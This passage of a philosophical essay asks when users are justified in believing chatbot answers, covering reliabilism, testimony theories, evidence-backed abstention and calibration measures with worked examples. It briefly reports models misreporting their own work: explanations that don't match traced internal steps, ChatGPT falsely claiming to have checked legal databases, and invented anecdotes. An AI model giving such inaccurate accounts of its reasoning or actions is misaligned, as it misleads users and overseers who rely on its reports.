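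The record must also be recent enough. Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable now than twenty years ago and asks which period a reliabilist should use, a question that comes up every few months with chatbots.

### What Schneider would require of a user

Schneider (2025), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, argues that chatbots don't give ordinary users justification on either kind of theory. She says they fail the reliabilist's standard because they make things up and because their workings are opaque. But opacity doesn't bear directly on reliability, since human eyesight worked well long before anyone understood it. Fabrication does, but only measurement can show whether it is frequent enough to make a chatbot unreliable for the questions at hand.

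Her internalist argument is more specific. Following a suggestion from the philosopher Steven Gubka, she says that users would have to be able to tell four things, or at least be confident that knowledgeable experts can:

1. how the system generated the answer;
2. where the "reasons" it used came from;
3. that nobody had tampered with the system;
4. how to trace what went wrong when an answer is incorrect.

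Someone who reads "Michio Sugeno" in a chat window can't do any of these. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because it may invent the explanation. Schneider adds that GPT-4's citations often had little to do with the text they accompanied, because the system attached them afterwards. Her complaint covers only GPT-4 as it was in August 2024, and we would need separate evidence to know whether newer systems' citations reveal the real grounds of an answer.

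Schneider thinks that, for now, users can't defer to experts as they do with doctors and textbooks. Companies keep many details of their models private, and their employees may feel pressure not to publicise defects. Insiders can't simply read off a model's reasoning either. She cites work from March 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers partly traced how one of their smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did a simple sum. The model's explanation of its steps didn't match the steps they found. Tracing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort and captured a fraction of the computation. Better tools could remove this obstacle.

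The four requirements ask for more than access internalism normally does. Most people who remember when Lincoln was born can't say how their brain produced the date or how to trace a mistake in it. Access internalism normally requires that believers have reasons they can become aware of, and a source's track record is such a reason, whatever goes on inside the source. Schneider might answer that an encyclopedia's editor could at least trace an error to a contributor and correct it. That helps people repair mistakes, but a reader who knows that an encyclopedia is accurate has good reason to believe it even if its editors have lost their files.

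What she calls the challenge of diachronic justification applies to any system that changes. Findings about a model at one time don't extend to later versions without further study, even if the name stays the same. The user with the 70% figure may be talking to a model that its developer altered last week. The old figure is still some evidence, just as a weather service's past record is still some evidence after a software update. But the user has to know roughly how much has changed, and most users don't know that anything has. Developers could fix much of this by rerunning the same tests after each update and publishing the results.

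### Vetting an unfamiliar source

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) says he believes a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, although he knows nothing about the shop's software. He asks whether he could trust a chatbot even that far. He says that even if he knew every detail of a model and its training, he still couldn't sensibly estimate how likely its answer was to be true. If so, Schneider's first requirement is insufficient as well as too strong.

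He is equally doubtful about a single percentage for reliability, because success varies with the model, the date, the topic and the wording of the question. That is a good reason to want narrower figures, such as one for a particular version of a model on questions about obscure prizes, but not to do without figures altogether.

Magnus's earlier work on Wikipedia described five methods that people use to vet claims online. He next asks how well each method works with a chatbot.

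People treat established sources as authorities and discount disreputable ones. Magnus denies that a chatbot can be an authority, because it models what people write and has no independent connection to what they write about. A chatbot asked for a chess move may give an illegal one or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He considers a counterexample from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small model only on records of Othello games and found that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot also learns from everything else people have written about Othello, including criticism of Shakespeare's play, and any of this can lead it astray. That may be so, but how often it happens is an empirical question, and a system that errs rarely enough can still be useful. Magnus also cites a 2023 incident in which ChatGPT assured a lawyer that it had checked legal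 databases for some court cases, though it had no way of consulting them. This example is dated, because a chatbot with a search tool can look cases up.

Someone who talks like a physicist usually knows some physics, so fluency in a person is a sign of knowledge. A chatbot becomes fluent by training on text, whether or not what it writes is correct. DeepSeek's reply naming Schmidhuber, for example, read perfectly well. Better models make fewer errors, but fluency still doesn't help a reader find the ones that remain.

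A reader can check a claim's content and reject it if it is too odd to be true. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name is enough to show that this is wrong. For the Rosenblatt question, the same check rules out "Golden Gate" but not Schmidhuber, who would be a believable winner. Magnus thinks that plausibility never counts in a chatbot's favour, because a chatbot can't distinguish a conjecture from an assertion and so gives no warning when it is guessing. This goes further than his evidence. If a model's hedges correlated with its errors, they would be a warning, and researchers can measure that correlation.

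A user can spot-check a source on things they already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", a word with a different meaning in research on models' confidence. ChatGPT 3.5 gave him pretty good answers about the argument from inductive risk, which many philosophers discuss, and often terrible ones about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers. When asked about the thesis without the earlier questions, it replied that it had no information, so the conversation about inductive risk had primed it to answer.

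The model in that example is old, but the problem is general. Magnus says it would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ended exactly where yours did. With a model it may not be a coincidence, because the facts a user can check are mostly well known, and well-known facts also appear most often in a model's training data. A user who tests a chatbot on Nobel laureates and then asks about the Rosenblatt Award may move from reliable answers to unreliable ones just when they can no longer check them.

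**Sampling** means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus says that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. The benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two sources each get 70% of award questions right, their errors are independent, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten names. They will agree on the right name 49% of the time and on the same wrong name 0.9% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 98% of the time. If the second source copies every mistake of the first, the figure stays at 70%. Chatbots that learned from many of the same web pages are probably somewhere in between. Adding the IEEE's booklet to the sample would help far more, but Magnus asks why anyone would then consult the chatbot.

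He admits that this survey doesn't prove chatbots untrustworthy, since there may be other methods and people can combine these five. His advice, adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, is to trust a chatbot only if you have a reason you can explain clearly. A record of independently checked answers to similar questions seems to qualify.

### No factual claim without evidence

*Position: The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the demand for inspectable grounds to system design. It proposes that in factual settings, a system should make an individual factual claim only if it can attach identifiers for accessible evidence that entails the claim, and must otherwise abstain. The paper presents this as urgent because models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which makes their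 parameters a worse and worse guide to where a fact came from.

Retrieval alone doesn't satisfy this rule, because the model can still state things that the retrieved documents don't support. The proposal separates the part of a system that writes claims from the part that authorises them, and includes a measure, the Parametric Leakage Ratio, of how many factual claims the system outputs without evidence.

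The rule would block the bare answer "Michio Sugeno", and also "I am 90% sure", since a percentage isn't a document. The system could assert the answer with a remembered reference if the part that authorises claims can open the IEEE's booklet and find Sugeno's name, even though the model produced the claim from memory. So the rule restricts what a system may assert but not how it produces the claim.

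The booklet's page entails that the IEEE listed Sugeno, but it doesn't entail that he won unless the booklet is accurate. A fan page that named Schmidhuber would support the wrong answer just as directly. The reader can inspect the page but still has to judge the source. The system also has to decide whether a page supports a claim, and if a language model decides this, it relies on its parameters.

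The rule also withholds some true answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the system finds supporting documents for 800 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. About 99% of the answers it gives are then correct, up from 90%, but it withholds 100 correct answers because it found no document for them. That trade-off could be worthwhile in a hospital but wouldn't be in a pub quiz.

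Human expertise counts against this demand as a general theory of justification. A doctor who recalls that two drugs interact badly often can't name the study that showed it, and people justifiably believe many things whose sources they have forgotten. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, gives a simpler example. People can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, yet most have never heard of the sense they are using, and those who believe there are only five senses are committed to denying that it exists. Fogelin doesn't think this makes their beliefs about their legs irrational or irresponsible. He concludes that the Norman example doesn't show that people have a duty to reflect critically on where their beliefs come from.

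A defender of the rule can reply that the doctor can look the interaction up if a patient asks, and answers to a licensing body. A machine can also search in seconds, so demanding documents from it is less of a burden than demanding them from a person. These are good arguments for adopting the rule where mistakes do serious harm, but they don't show that every answer without a document is unjustified. Patients trust doctors who cite nothing partly because they know examiners have tested those doctors, often without letting them consult a book. Benchmark results can similarly give people a reason to trust a model's answers without inspecting the grounds for each one.

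### A test for justified knowledge, and a survey

Fierro and colleagues propose a test for whether a model knows something, using the definition of knowledge that requires justification. The statement must be true, and the model must give it high confidence. Researchers must also be able to attribute this belief either to training data that states the fact unambiguously or to reasoning that derives it from established facts.

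Fierro and colleagues tried this test on "platypuses are mammals" with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model's answer was that platypuses are mammals. The step-by-step explanation they asked for listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and noted that the match was imperfect. The steps were correct, so they concluded that the model knew the fact in this sense. The same model failed a different test, which requires consistent beliefs but no justification. Its answers included the claims that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals.

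Whether the model's first answer in this example was justified depends on what counts as a justification. The model wrote its explanation in response to a second question, and the test doesn't establish that it reached the first answer that way. The researchers could check the steps, so they had good reasons for the belief, but the model may have held it for other reasons. The Rosenblatt question is harder because nobody can derive the winner of a prize from general principles. Only the first kind of justification is available, so someone would have to trace the answer to a training document such as the IEEE's booklet. A researcher with access to the training data might manage that, but an ordinary user couldn't.

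Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated definitions of knowledge on a five-point scale, and "agree" in the table means either of the top two ratings.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is justified true belief: agree | 47% | 57% |
| Knowledge is belief reached through intellectual virtue: agree | 62% | 57% |
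| Language models know things now: yes | 11% | 34% |
| Language models know things now: no | 54% | 31% |
| Language models could know things in theory: yes | 24% | 55% |
| Language models could know things in theory: no | 33% | 21% |

The philosophers were much more doubtful about models than about non-human entities in general, since only 22% denied that non-human entities can know things. The groups are small, though. With about 53 philosophers, the 47% figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points even if they were a random sample of the profession. Opinions about what models know may also have changed since 2024.

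The answers also don't show how many respondents think that grounds must be open to inspection. Fierro and colleagues include that requirement in their definition for language models, where "justified" means that people can at least partly interpret the model or its inference. A reliabilist could agree that knowledge requires justification and still say that a model's unexplained answer is justified.

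## Whether to treat the model as a witness, an instrument or neither

A user with no test results or documents might still be entitled to believe the answer "Michio Sugeno", as people believe much of what strangers tell them. That depends partly on what kind of source a model is. On some views, you may believe what a person tells you unless you have a reason for doubt, but you always need a positive reason to rely on a watch. Ganapini (2021) draws this contrast in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)* while summarising the work of the philosopher Billy Wheeler, and adds that we can blame a person for telling us something false but not, strictly, a watch. If a model counted as a witness, the user might be entitled to believe it without a positive reason to trust it.

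### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people tell one another, in or out of court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the main dispute with a speaker you know nothing about. You can't say whether this person often speaks the truth, but you have no good reason to doubt them, so you believe them. Philosophers disagree about whether your belief is justified.

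*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) defines reductionism as the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't themselves be testimony. They have to come from perception, memory, past experience or something similar. This is stricter than it looks for chatbot users, because someone who reads that a model gets 70% of award questions right is relying on the testers' testimony. For a reductionist, the user's reasons for believing the testers must ultimately rest on something the user has observed, such as published test results matching the user's own experience.

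Anti-reductionists hold that testimony can justify a belief by itself, as long as the hearer has no reason to doubt it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists several arguments for asking less of hearers. One is that people have checked too few statements themselves to justify how much they trust others. Another is that young children learn from adults long before they can assess anyone's reliability. These arguments are weaker for chatbots. Unlike a young child, an adult who asks about the Rosenblatt Award already knows how to look things up, and researchers can check thousands of a model's answers against a key.

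On the assurance view, the justification comes from the relationship between speaker and hearer. A speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a reason to believe it that isn't evidence. Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust, which Álvarez and Espinosa discuss, helps to show what a machine might lack. You trust someone predictively if you depend on them to do something and predict that they will. You trust them affectively if you expect them to do it because you depend on them. A user can trust a model predictively, much as one trusts a thermometer. If an IEEE employee told you that Sugeno won, you could also expect her to take care because you were relying on her, and you could reproach her if she hadn't.

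According to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), most discussions of AI ethics take for granted that machines can't be moral agents, and trace responsibility back to human beings. If machines can't be moral agents, a model can't vouch for Sugeno. The model's developer could, but companies that run chatbots usually warn users that answers may be wrong, which is close to declining to vouch for any particular answer.

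### Wheeler's case for robot witnesses

Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that some machines are witnesses. He works within reliabilism, which treats a good thermometer and a truthful friend much alike because both tend to produce true beliefs. The difference, he argues, is that only a witness can deceive. Engineers can design some robots to deceive, so on his view those robots can testify.

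Bernard Williams denied in 1973 that a machine could be insincere. As Álvarez and Espinosa report, he thought that if something interrupts the link between a machine's inner state and its output, the machine has simply broken down. Wheeler has a good answer, because a machine built to deceive isn't broken when it deceives. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, describes Wheeler's standard as an ability to deceive or withhold information depending on the situation, and doubts that chatbots like ChatGPT had this ability. But a company can instruct a chatbot to keep something from its users, which at least looks like withholding.

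Wheeler also considers how people treat robots. If people come to regard robots as honest or deceitful, Ganapini explains, robots may in practice take part in the bonds of trust that testimony exists to create.

None of this entitles the user to believe "Michio Sugeno" by default. A witness calls for more caution than a thermometer because a witness can lie as well as be wrong. On the reliabilist theory that Wheeler applies, a machine's testimony justifies a belief only if the machine is reliable. To show that users may believe a machine by default, he would have to add anti-reductionism and show that it covers robots as well as people.

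### Freiman's separate category

How easily a machine can qualify as a witness depends on the theory of testimony. *Giving Robots a Voice* finds that two of the three well-known approaches it surveys tie testimony to having mental states. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the mainstream theories exclude machines because they assume a human speaker. These theories require the speaker to intend to testify, to be open to judgement as a rational and responsible person, and to be someone a hearer can trust. Trust here means more than reliance, since by Annette Baier's test people can betray you but artefacts can only disappoint you.

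Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony". But she accepts that a passenger who learns that nobody is speaking can still have good grounds for believing the announcement. So a philosopher can deny that a machine's output is testimony and still think that people are justified in believing it.

Freiman agrees that chatbots have no intentions and can't be responsible or trusted in Baier's sense. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

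1. The output states a proposition, or lets the user infer one.
2. An AI generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
3. The user experiences it much as they would experience the same message from a person.

A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction fails the second condition. A phone that reads out a text message from your brother also fails it, because the testimony is his. "Michio Sugeno" in a chat window meets all three conditions.

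The category describes chatbots well, but it doesn't help a user decide what to believe. On Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. He doesn't require the model to be reliable or the user to have any reason to trust it. A program that picked Sugeno at random from four names would therefore give its user knowledge, which is the mistake that William's coin toss illustrates. Freiman may only have meant to mark out a kind of source, but then he still needs to explain when that source justifies a belief. Iizuka makes the same complaint about "technology-based beliefs", the category Freiman proposed earlier in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023).

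Freiman wants to hold the people and institutions behind a model responsible for its answers. Many people contribute to a chatbot, including those who wrote its training text and those who built it, and he leaves open how to divide responsibility among them. Someone who believed the answer that Schmidhuber won would therefore have trouble working out who was responsible for it.

Other philosophers keep the old concept of testimony and explain why people talk to chatbots as if it applied. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, shares Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, but argues that users play a game of make-believe in which they do. Such games can teach people about the real world. If you imagine Italy as a boot, you can learn where Crotone is by hearing that it is on the arch. Similarly, a user can learn something about the award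 by pretending that the model has told them who won. Mallory offers no general theory of when to believe chatbots, because he thinks different systems deserve different levels of confidence.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, criticises attempts like Freiman's to revise old concepts or invent new ones. It recommends modelling AI systems as human witnesses without claiming that they are, much as scientists model gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. The approach is useful only where AI systems resemble human witnesses, and someone has to find out where they do.

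### Reading a model like a thermometer

The plain instrument view avoids most of these questions. People learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no intentions and can't be blamed. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, similarly treats language models as computational artefacts that people use for many cognitive tasks.

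Ernest Sosa's theory of instruments, which Iizuka adopts with changes, sets two conditions for a justified belief. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it work repeatedly or heard from others that it does. BonJour's outside observer, who knows Norman's record, would meet both conditions.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so nobody could ever be justified in believing a clock. Iizuka answers that people who see a clock at 1:55:06 normally believe only that it is about 1:55. This answer works for quantities but not for names, because nobody can believe that the winner was approximately Sugeno. The nearest equivalent is to believe that the winner was probably Sugeno.

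Iizuka also points out that a clock can be useful even if it is always wrong. Someone who sets a clock ten minutes fast and sees it read 1:55 knows that the time is about 1:45. The clock must be stable, meaning that its readings vary with the time in a constant way, and the user must know how to convert them. ChatGPT had a comparable fault when it translated philosophy into Japanese. It often used a word for losing a contest where "defeat" meant defeating a justification. Someone who had noticed this could substitute the right word.

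A wrong prizewinner is harder to correct than a clock that is ten minutes fast. You can subtract ten minutes from the clock's reading, but knowing that 30% of a model's answers about awards are wrong doesn't tell you which ones, or who won instead. Knowing a more specific pattern of error would help. Suppose users found that a model, when unsure about an obscure prize, tended to name the most famous person in the field. The answer "Jürgen Schmidhuber" would then be weak evidence that Schmidhuber won, while an answer naming the less famous Michio Sugeno would be better evidence that he did. Iizuka compares interpreting answers this way to the story of Joseph Kennedy, who supposedly decided to sell his shares after hearing a shoeshine boy recommend buying.

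These examples lead Iizuka to classify beliefs by how the user treats the source. A user who takes "Michio Sugeno" at face value treats the model as a witness, and one who interprets the output using the model's known tendencies treats it as an instrument. The same user can do both on the same day. Chatbots are well suited to being treated as instruments because anyone can try many versions of a question without being rude, and millions of users can share the faults they find in the same system.

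Users who take answers at face value can still be selective about which ones they believe. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Let *a* be the probability that the source's claim is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a claim the user believes is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

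If a source is right 60% of the time and a user judges its claims correctly 90% of the time, then 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%, of the claims the user accepts are true. So a discerning user can form good beliefs from a mediocre source.

Most users would not be discerning about the Rosenblatt question, though. If they can't tell right names from wrong ones, *b* is 50%, and their beliefs are exactly as accurate as the model's answers. They could do worse if they favour names they have heard before, perhaps accepting Schmidhuber and rejecting Sugeno. If the model is right 70% of the time and users judge correctly only 40% of the time, the formula gives about 61%, which is lower than the 70% they would get by believing everything. Iizuka admits that nobody yet knows how well people filter chatbot answers, and Magnus's survey of vetting methods gives little reason for optimism about obscure facts.

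### The charge of indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes speakers who pay no attention to whether what they say is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is a bullshitter too. As Fisher explains, they distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They think a chatbot without mental states still produces the soft kind, because it has no attitude towards truth.

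Fisher replies that something without a mind isn't a speaker either, any more than the wind says "shhh" when it blows through trees. She suggests defining "mindless bullshitting" in a way that doesn't need a speaker, as producing a proposition in answer to a factual question without having assessed whether it is true. A model that only predicts the next word does this, but one that checks its answers first does not.

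In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a fall in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. Given the same prompt in November, it answered that there was no record of the event. Fisher uses the change to illustrate what checking could achieve, though she notes that other users still got invented stories.

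The charge of bullshitting concerns a model's aims or procedures and has no fixed connection with accuracy. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Fisher adds that a model can stop bullshitting by consulting even bad sources, since she requires only some attempt to assess the truth. By that standard, a model that repeated Schmidhuber's name after finding it on a careless fan page would not be bullshitting, while one that recalled Sugeno's name without any check would be, even if its recall process were right 99 times in 100.

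If the charge is true, it removes some justifications but not others. Suppose a tour guide recites an accurate script about a cathedral without caring whether it is true. A visitor who believed her because she seemed sincere loses that reason on finding out, but one who has checked the script against a good history of the building still has good reason to believe it. Similarly, a user can't reason that the model would not have named Sugeno unless it cared about getting the answer right. But the user can still rely on how often the model is right, as people do with thermometers.

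Indifference would matter to that second user if it caused more errors, but those errors would lower the model's test scores, so the user would not need to consider indifference separately. The charge of indifference is also weaker against current chatbots than against a program that only imitates text, because developers also train chatbots to give correct answers. If a model also had an internal signal of whether its answers were right, and withheld them when the signal was weak, it would arguably have assessed its answers in Fisher's sense.

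### What to do with "Michio Sugeno"

How these accounts differ in practice depends on what the user knows. The table compares a user who knows nothing about the model's accuracy with one who knows that it gets 70% of similar questions right.

| Account | User who knows nothing about accuracy | User who knows the 70% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Don't believe it yet | Treat it as about 70% likely, given independent reason to trust the testers |
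| Anti-reductionism, extended to machines | Believe it | Don't believe it outright, because the error rate is a reason for doubt |
| Assurance view | Don't take the model's word for it, since it can't vouch for anything | Use the figure as evidence, without treating the answer as a promise |
| Wheeler's reliabilism | Believing it is justified only if the model is reliable on such questions, which the user can't tell | Don't believe it outright, since 70% is too low |
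| Freiman's AI-testimony | Classify it as AI-testimony, then find another basis for deciding | The same, with the figure as a possible basis |
| Instrument view | Don't rely on it yet | Treat it as about 70% likely |

Only the extended form of anti-reductionism lets the first user simply believe the answer, and oddly, it no longer does so once the user learns that the model is usually right. An anti-reductionist can explain this, since the user has also learned that the model is wrong 30% of the time. But few users know as little as the first one. Anyone who has heard that chatbots sometimes invent facts already has some reason for doubt, and that reason applies to subjects like an obscure prize.

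## The view that justification comes in degrees set by calibrated confidence

On several of these accounts, a user who knows that a model gets 70% of similar questions right should treat "Michio Sugeno" as about 70% likely to be correct. But that rate is the same for every answer, and the model may have much better support for some answers than for others. A separate confidence for each answer could reflect those differences. On the view that justification comes in degrees, "Michio Sugeno. I am 90% sure" can justify 90% confidence that he won, provided that about 90% of the answers the model labels this way are true.

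The model has to tell the user how confident it is. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a model that is 60% confident about when the steam engine was invented. Even if such answers are right 60% of the time, the model misleads its user when it states the date without expressing any doubt.

### Justified degrees of confidence

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. Reliabilism as it stands doesn't cover credences. Tang explains in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that a reliable process is one that produces mostly true beliefs, but a credence of 0.6 that Sugeno won is neither true nor false.

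*What is justified credence?* (2018) introduces the problem with two people who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that about nine in ten days like today are followed by a sunny day. Halim just likes the sun. Her confidence seems justified and his doesn't.

Jeff Dunn's solution is to count a process as reliable if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.6 are true, and likewise for every other credence. The count includes what the process would have produced in similar circumstances. Tang looks instead at the ground for a credence, which is whatever the person bases it on. On this view, a credence of 0.9 is justified if about 90% of claims with that sort of ground are true. *What is justified credence?* argues that the two proposals give the same verdicts once Dunn's also takes account of grounds.

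A chatbot user's ground for believing an answer might be that the model gave it with 90% confidence. If nine in ten such answers are true, a credence of 0.9 is justified on both proposals, even if the user has never seen the model's track record.

Better evidence can override a calibrated confidence level. Suppose half the balls in an urn are white, and you draw one and see that it is white and numbered 73. If you consider only its number, a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white matches the odds, but you would be ignoring the color you can see. A user who has read Sugeno's name in the IEEE's booklet and still relies on the model's 90% confidence makes the same mistake.

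### Deferring to a source's probabilities

Bayesian epistemology treats credences as probabilities, which people should revise by the rules of probability when they get new evidence. Its simplest rule for deferring to an expert is called Reflection:

P(Sugeno won | the expert's probability that he won is *x*) = *x*.

According to *Learning from Experts* (2008), Lindley called an expert "probability calibrated" if the decision-maker adopts the expert's opinion as their own, for example by assigning a probability of 0.9 when the expert does. Calibration in this sense depends on the decision-maker's attitude, whereas researchers who test language models measure how often answers are right. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) prove in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* that the two ideas share a mathematical form. For yes-or-no outcomes,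 a forecaster is calibrated exactly when the true distribution of outcomes "reflects" the forecasts. They add that this doesn't make recipients trust the forecasts. A user still needs some evidence that the model is calibrated.

You can defer to an expert without satisfying Reflection. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that you count as deferring to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. A blog post about their work, *local trust*, gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. You think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learned that Alice's forecast was exactly 75%, you would move to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather let her choose whether to bet on rain than choose using your 40%, whatever the stakes. The best option would be to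 hear her forecast and then use your 70%.

A user can treat a model in the same way. If its answers at 75% confidence are right 70% of the time, the user should read 75% as 70%. The user can also defer to the model on only some questions, and might rely on its confidence about capital cities but not about prizes.

Dorst and colleagues' weaker rule also handles sources that doubt themselves, such as a model that gives a claim 90% confidence and adds that this confidence may be unreliable. Reflection leads to a contradiction when an expert isn't certain of being the expert. If you suppose that this person is the expert, you must be certain of it, but Reflection requires you to copy the expert's doubt. The weaker rule avoids this contradiction.

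Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks the outputs of a sufficiently reliable AI system should count as one contribution to a user's total evidence rather than replace the user's own reasons.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers *N* questions. It gives answer *i* a confidence *p*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *r* that it uses,

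P(*y* = 1 | *p* = *r*) = *r*.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. If bin *k* contains *n*ₖ answers with average confidence *c*ₖ, and a share *a*ₖ of them are right, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, warn that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins. For example, suppose a model gives 55% to 50 answers, of which 80% are right, and 95% to another 50, of which 70% are right. With one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the error is zero. With a bin for each group, it is 0.25.

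The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model gives it confidence *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* = *q*, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term is smallest when *q* is close to 0 or 1, so the score also rewards a model for separating answers that are almost certainly right from those almost certainly wrong.

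That separation is discrimination, and researchers often measure it by **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their confidences *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Then

AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻).

A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

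Three hypothetical models each get 60 out of 100 questions right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to all 100 answers. Model B assigns 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C gives the same answers as B but is overconfident, assigning 100% where B assigns 90% and 90% where B assigns 30%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
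| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. B's is 0.09 on its confident answers and 0.21 on the others, which averages to 0.15. B's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. B gives the right answer higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and equal confidence in 750, which count half. Its AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

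A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps the user decide which answers to believe. Suppose acting on a right answer gains one point and acting on a wrong one loses two. Someone who acts on all of A's answers loses 20 points, so it is better to ignore them. Someone who acts only on B's confident answers gains 45 points and loses 10, for a total of 35. The user could have predicted this total, since 50 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 35. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that probabilities are useful because they allow this kind of prediction. If they are calibrated over cases with equal stakes, choosing the option with the highest expected payoff produces the highest actual total.

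C is less of a problem than its scores suggest, because a user who knows its record can read 100% as 90% and 90% as 30%, much as Iizuka's clock-watcher subtracts ten minutes. C is then as useful as B. A's numbers can't be improved this way because they are all the same. A program could attach 60% to each of A's answers without examining the question, so calibration alone is a low bar.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are to predict, so they are comparable only on the same questions. A program that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence each time has an expected score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as a baseline. That is lower, and therefore better, than A's 0.24, although A is right far more often.

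### One claim belongs to many groups

Calibration describes a set of claims, but someone who asks about the Rosenblatt Award wants to know about one claim. Höltgen writes that calibration tells you how many events will occur "without telling you which ones". If Model B gives its answer about the award 90% confidence, that number doesn't show whether the answer is one of the 45 right ones or one of the 5 wrong ones.

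Whether a model counts as calibrated also depends on which set of answers is measured, a difficulty similar to the generality problem for reliabilism. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 900 are right, but only 60 of the 100 answers about awards are right. The model is calibrated over the whole set, yet 90% confidence in its award answer about Sugeno looks much too high.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim that calibrated risk scores "mean the same thing" for members of different social groups. Every individual belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated in some will be miscalibrated in others. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor we can define a group of just the cases it gets wrong.

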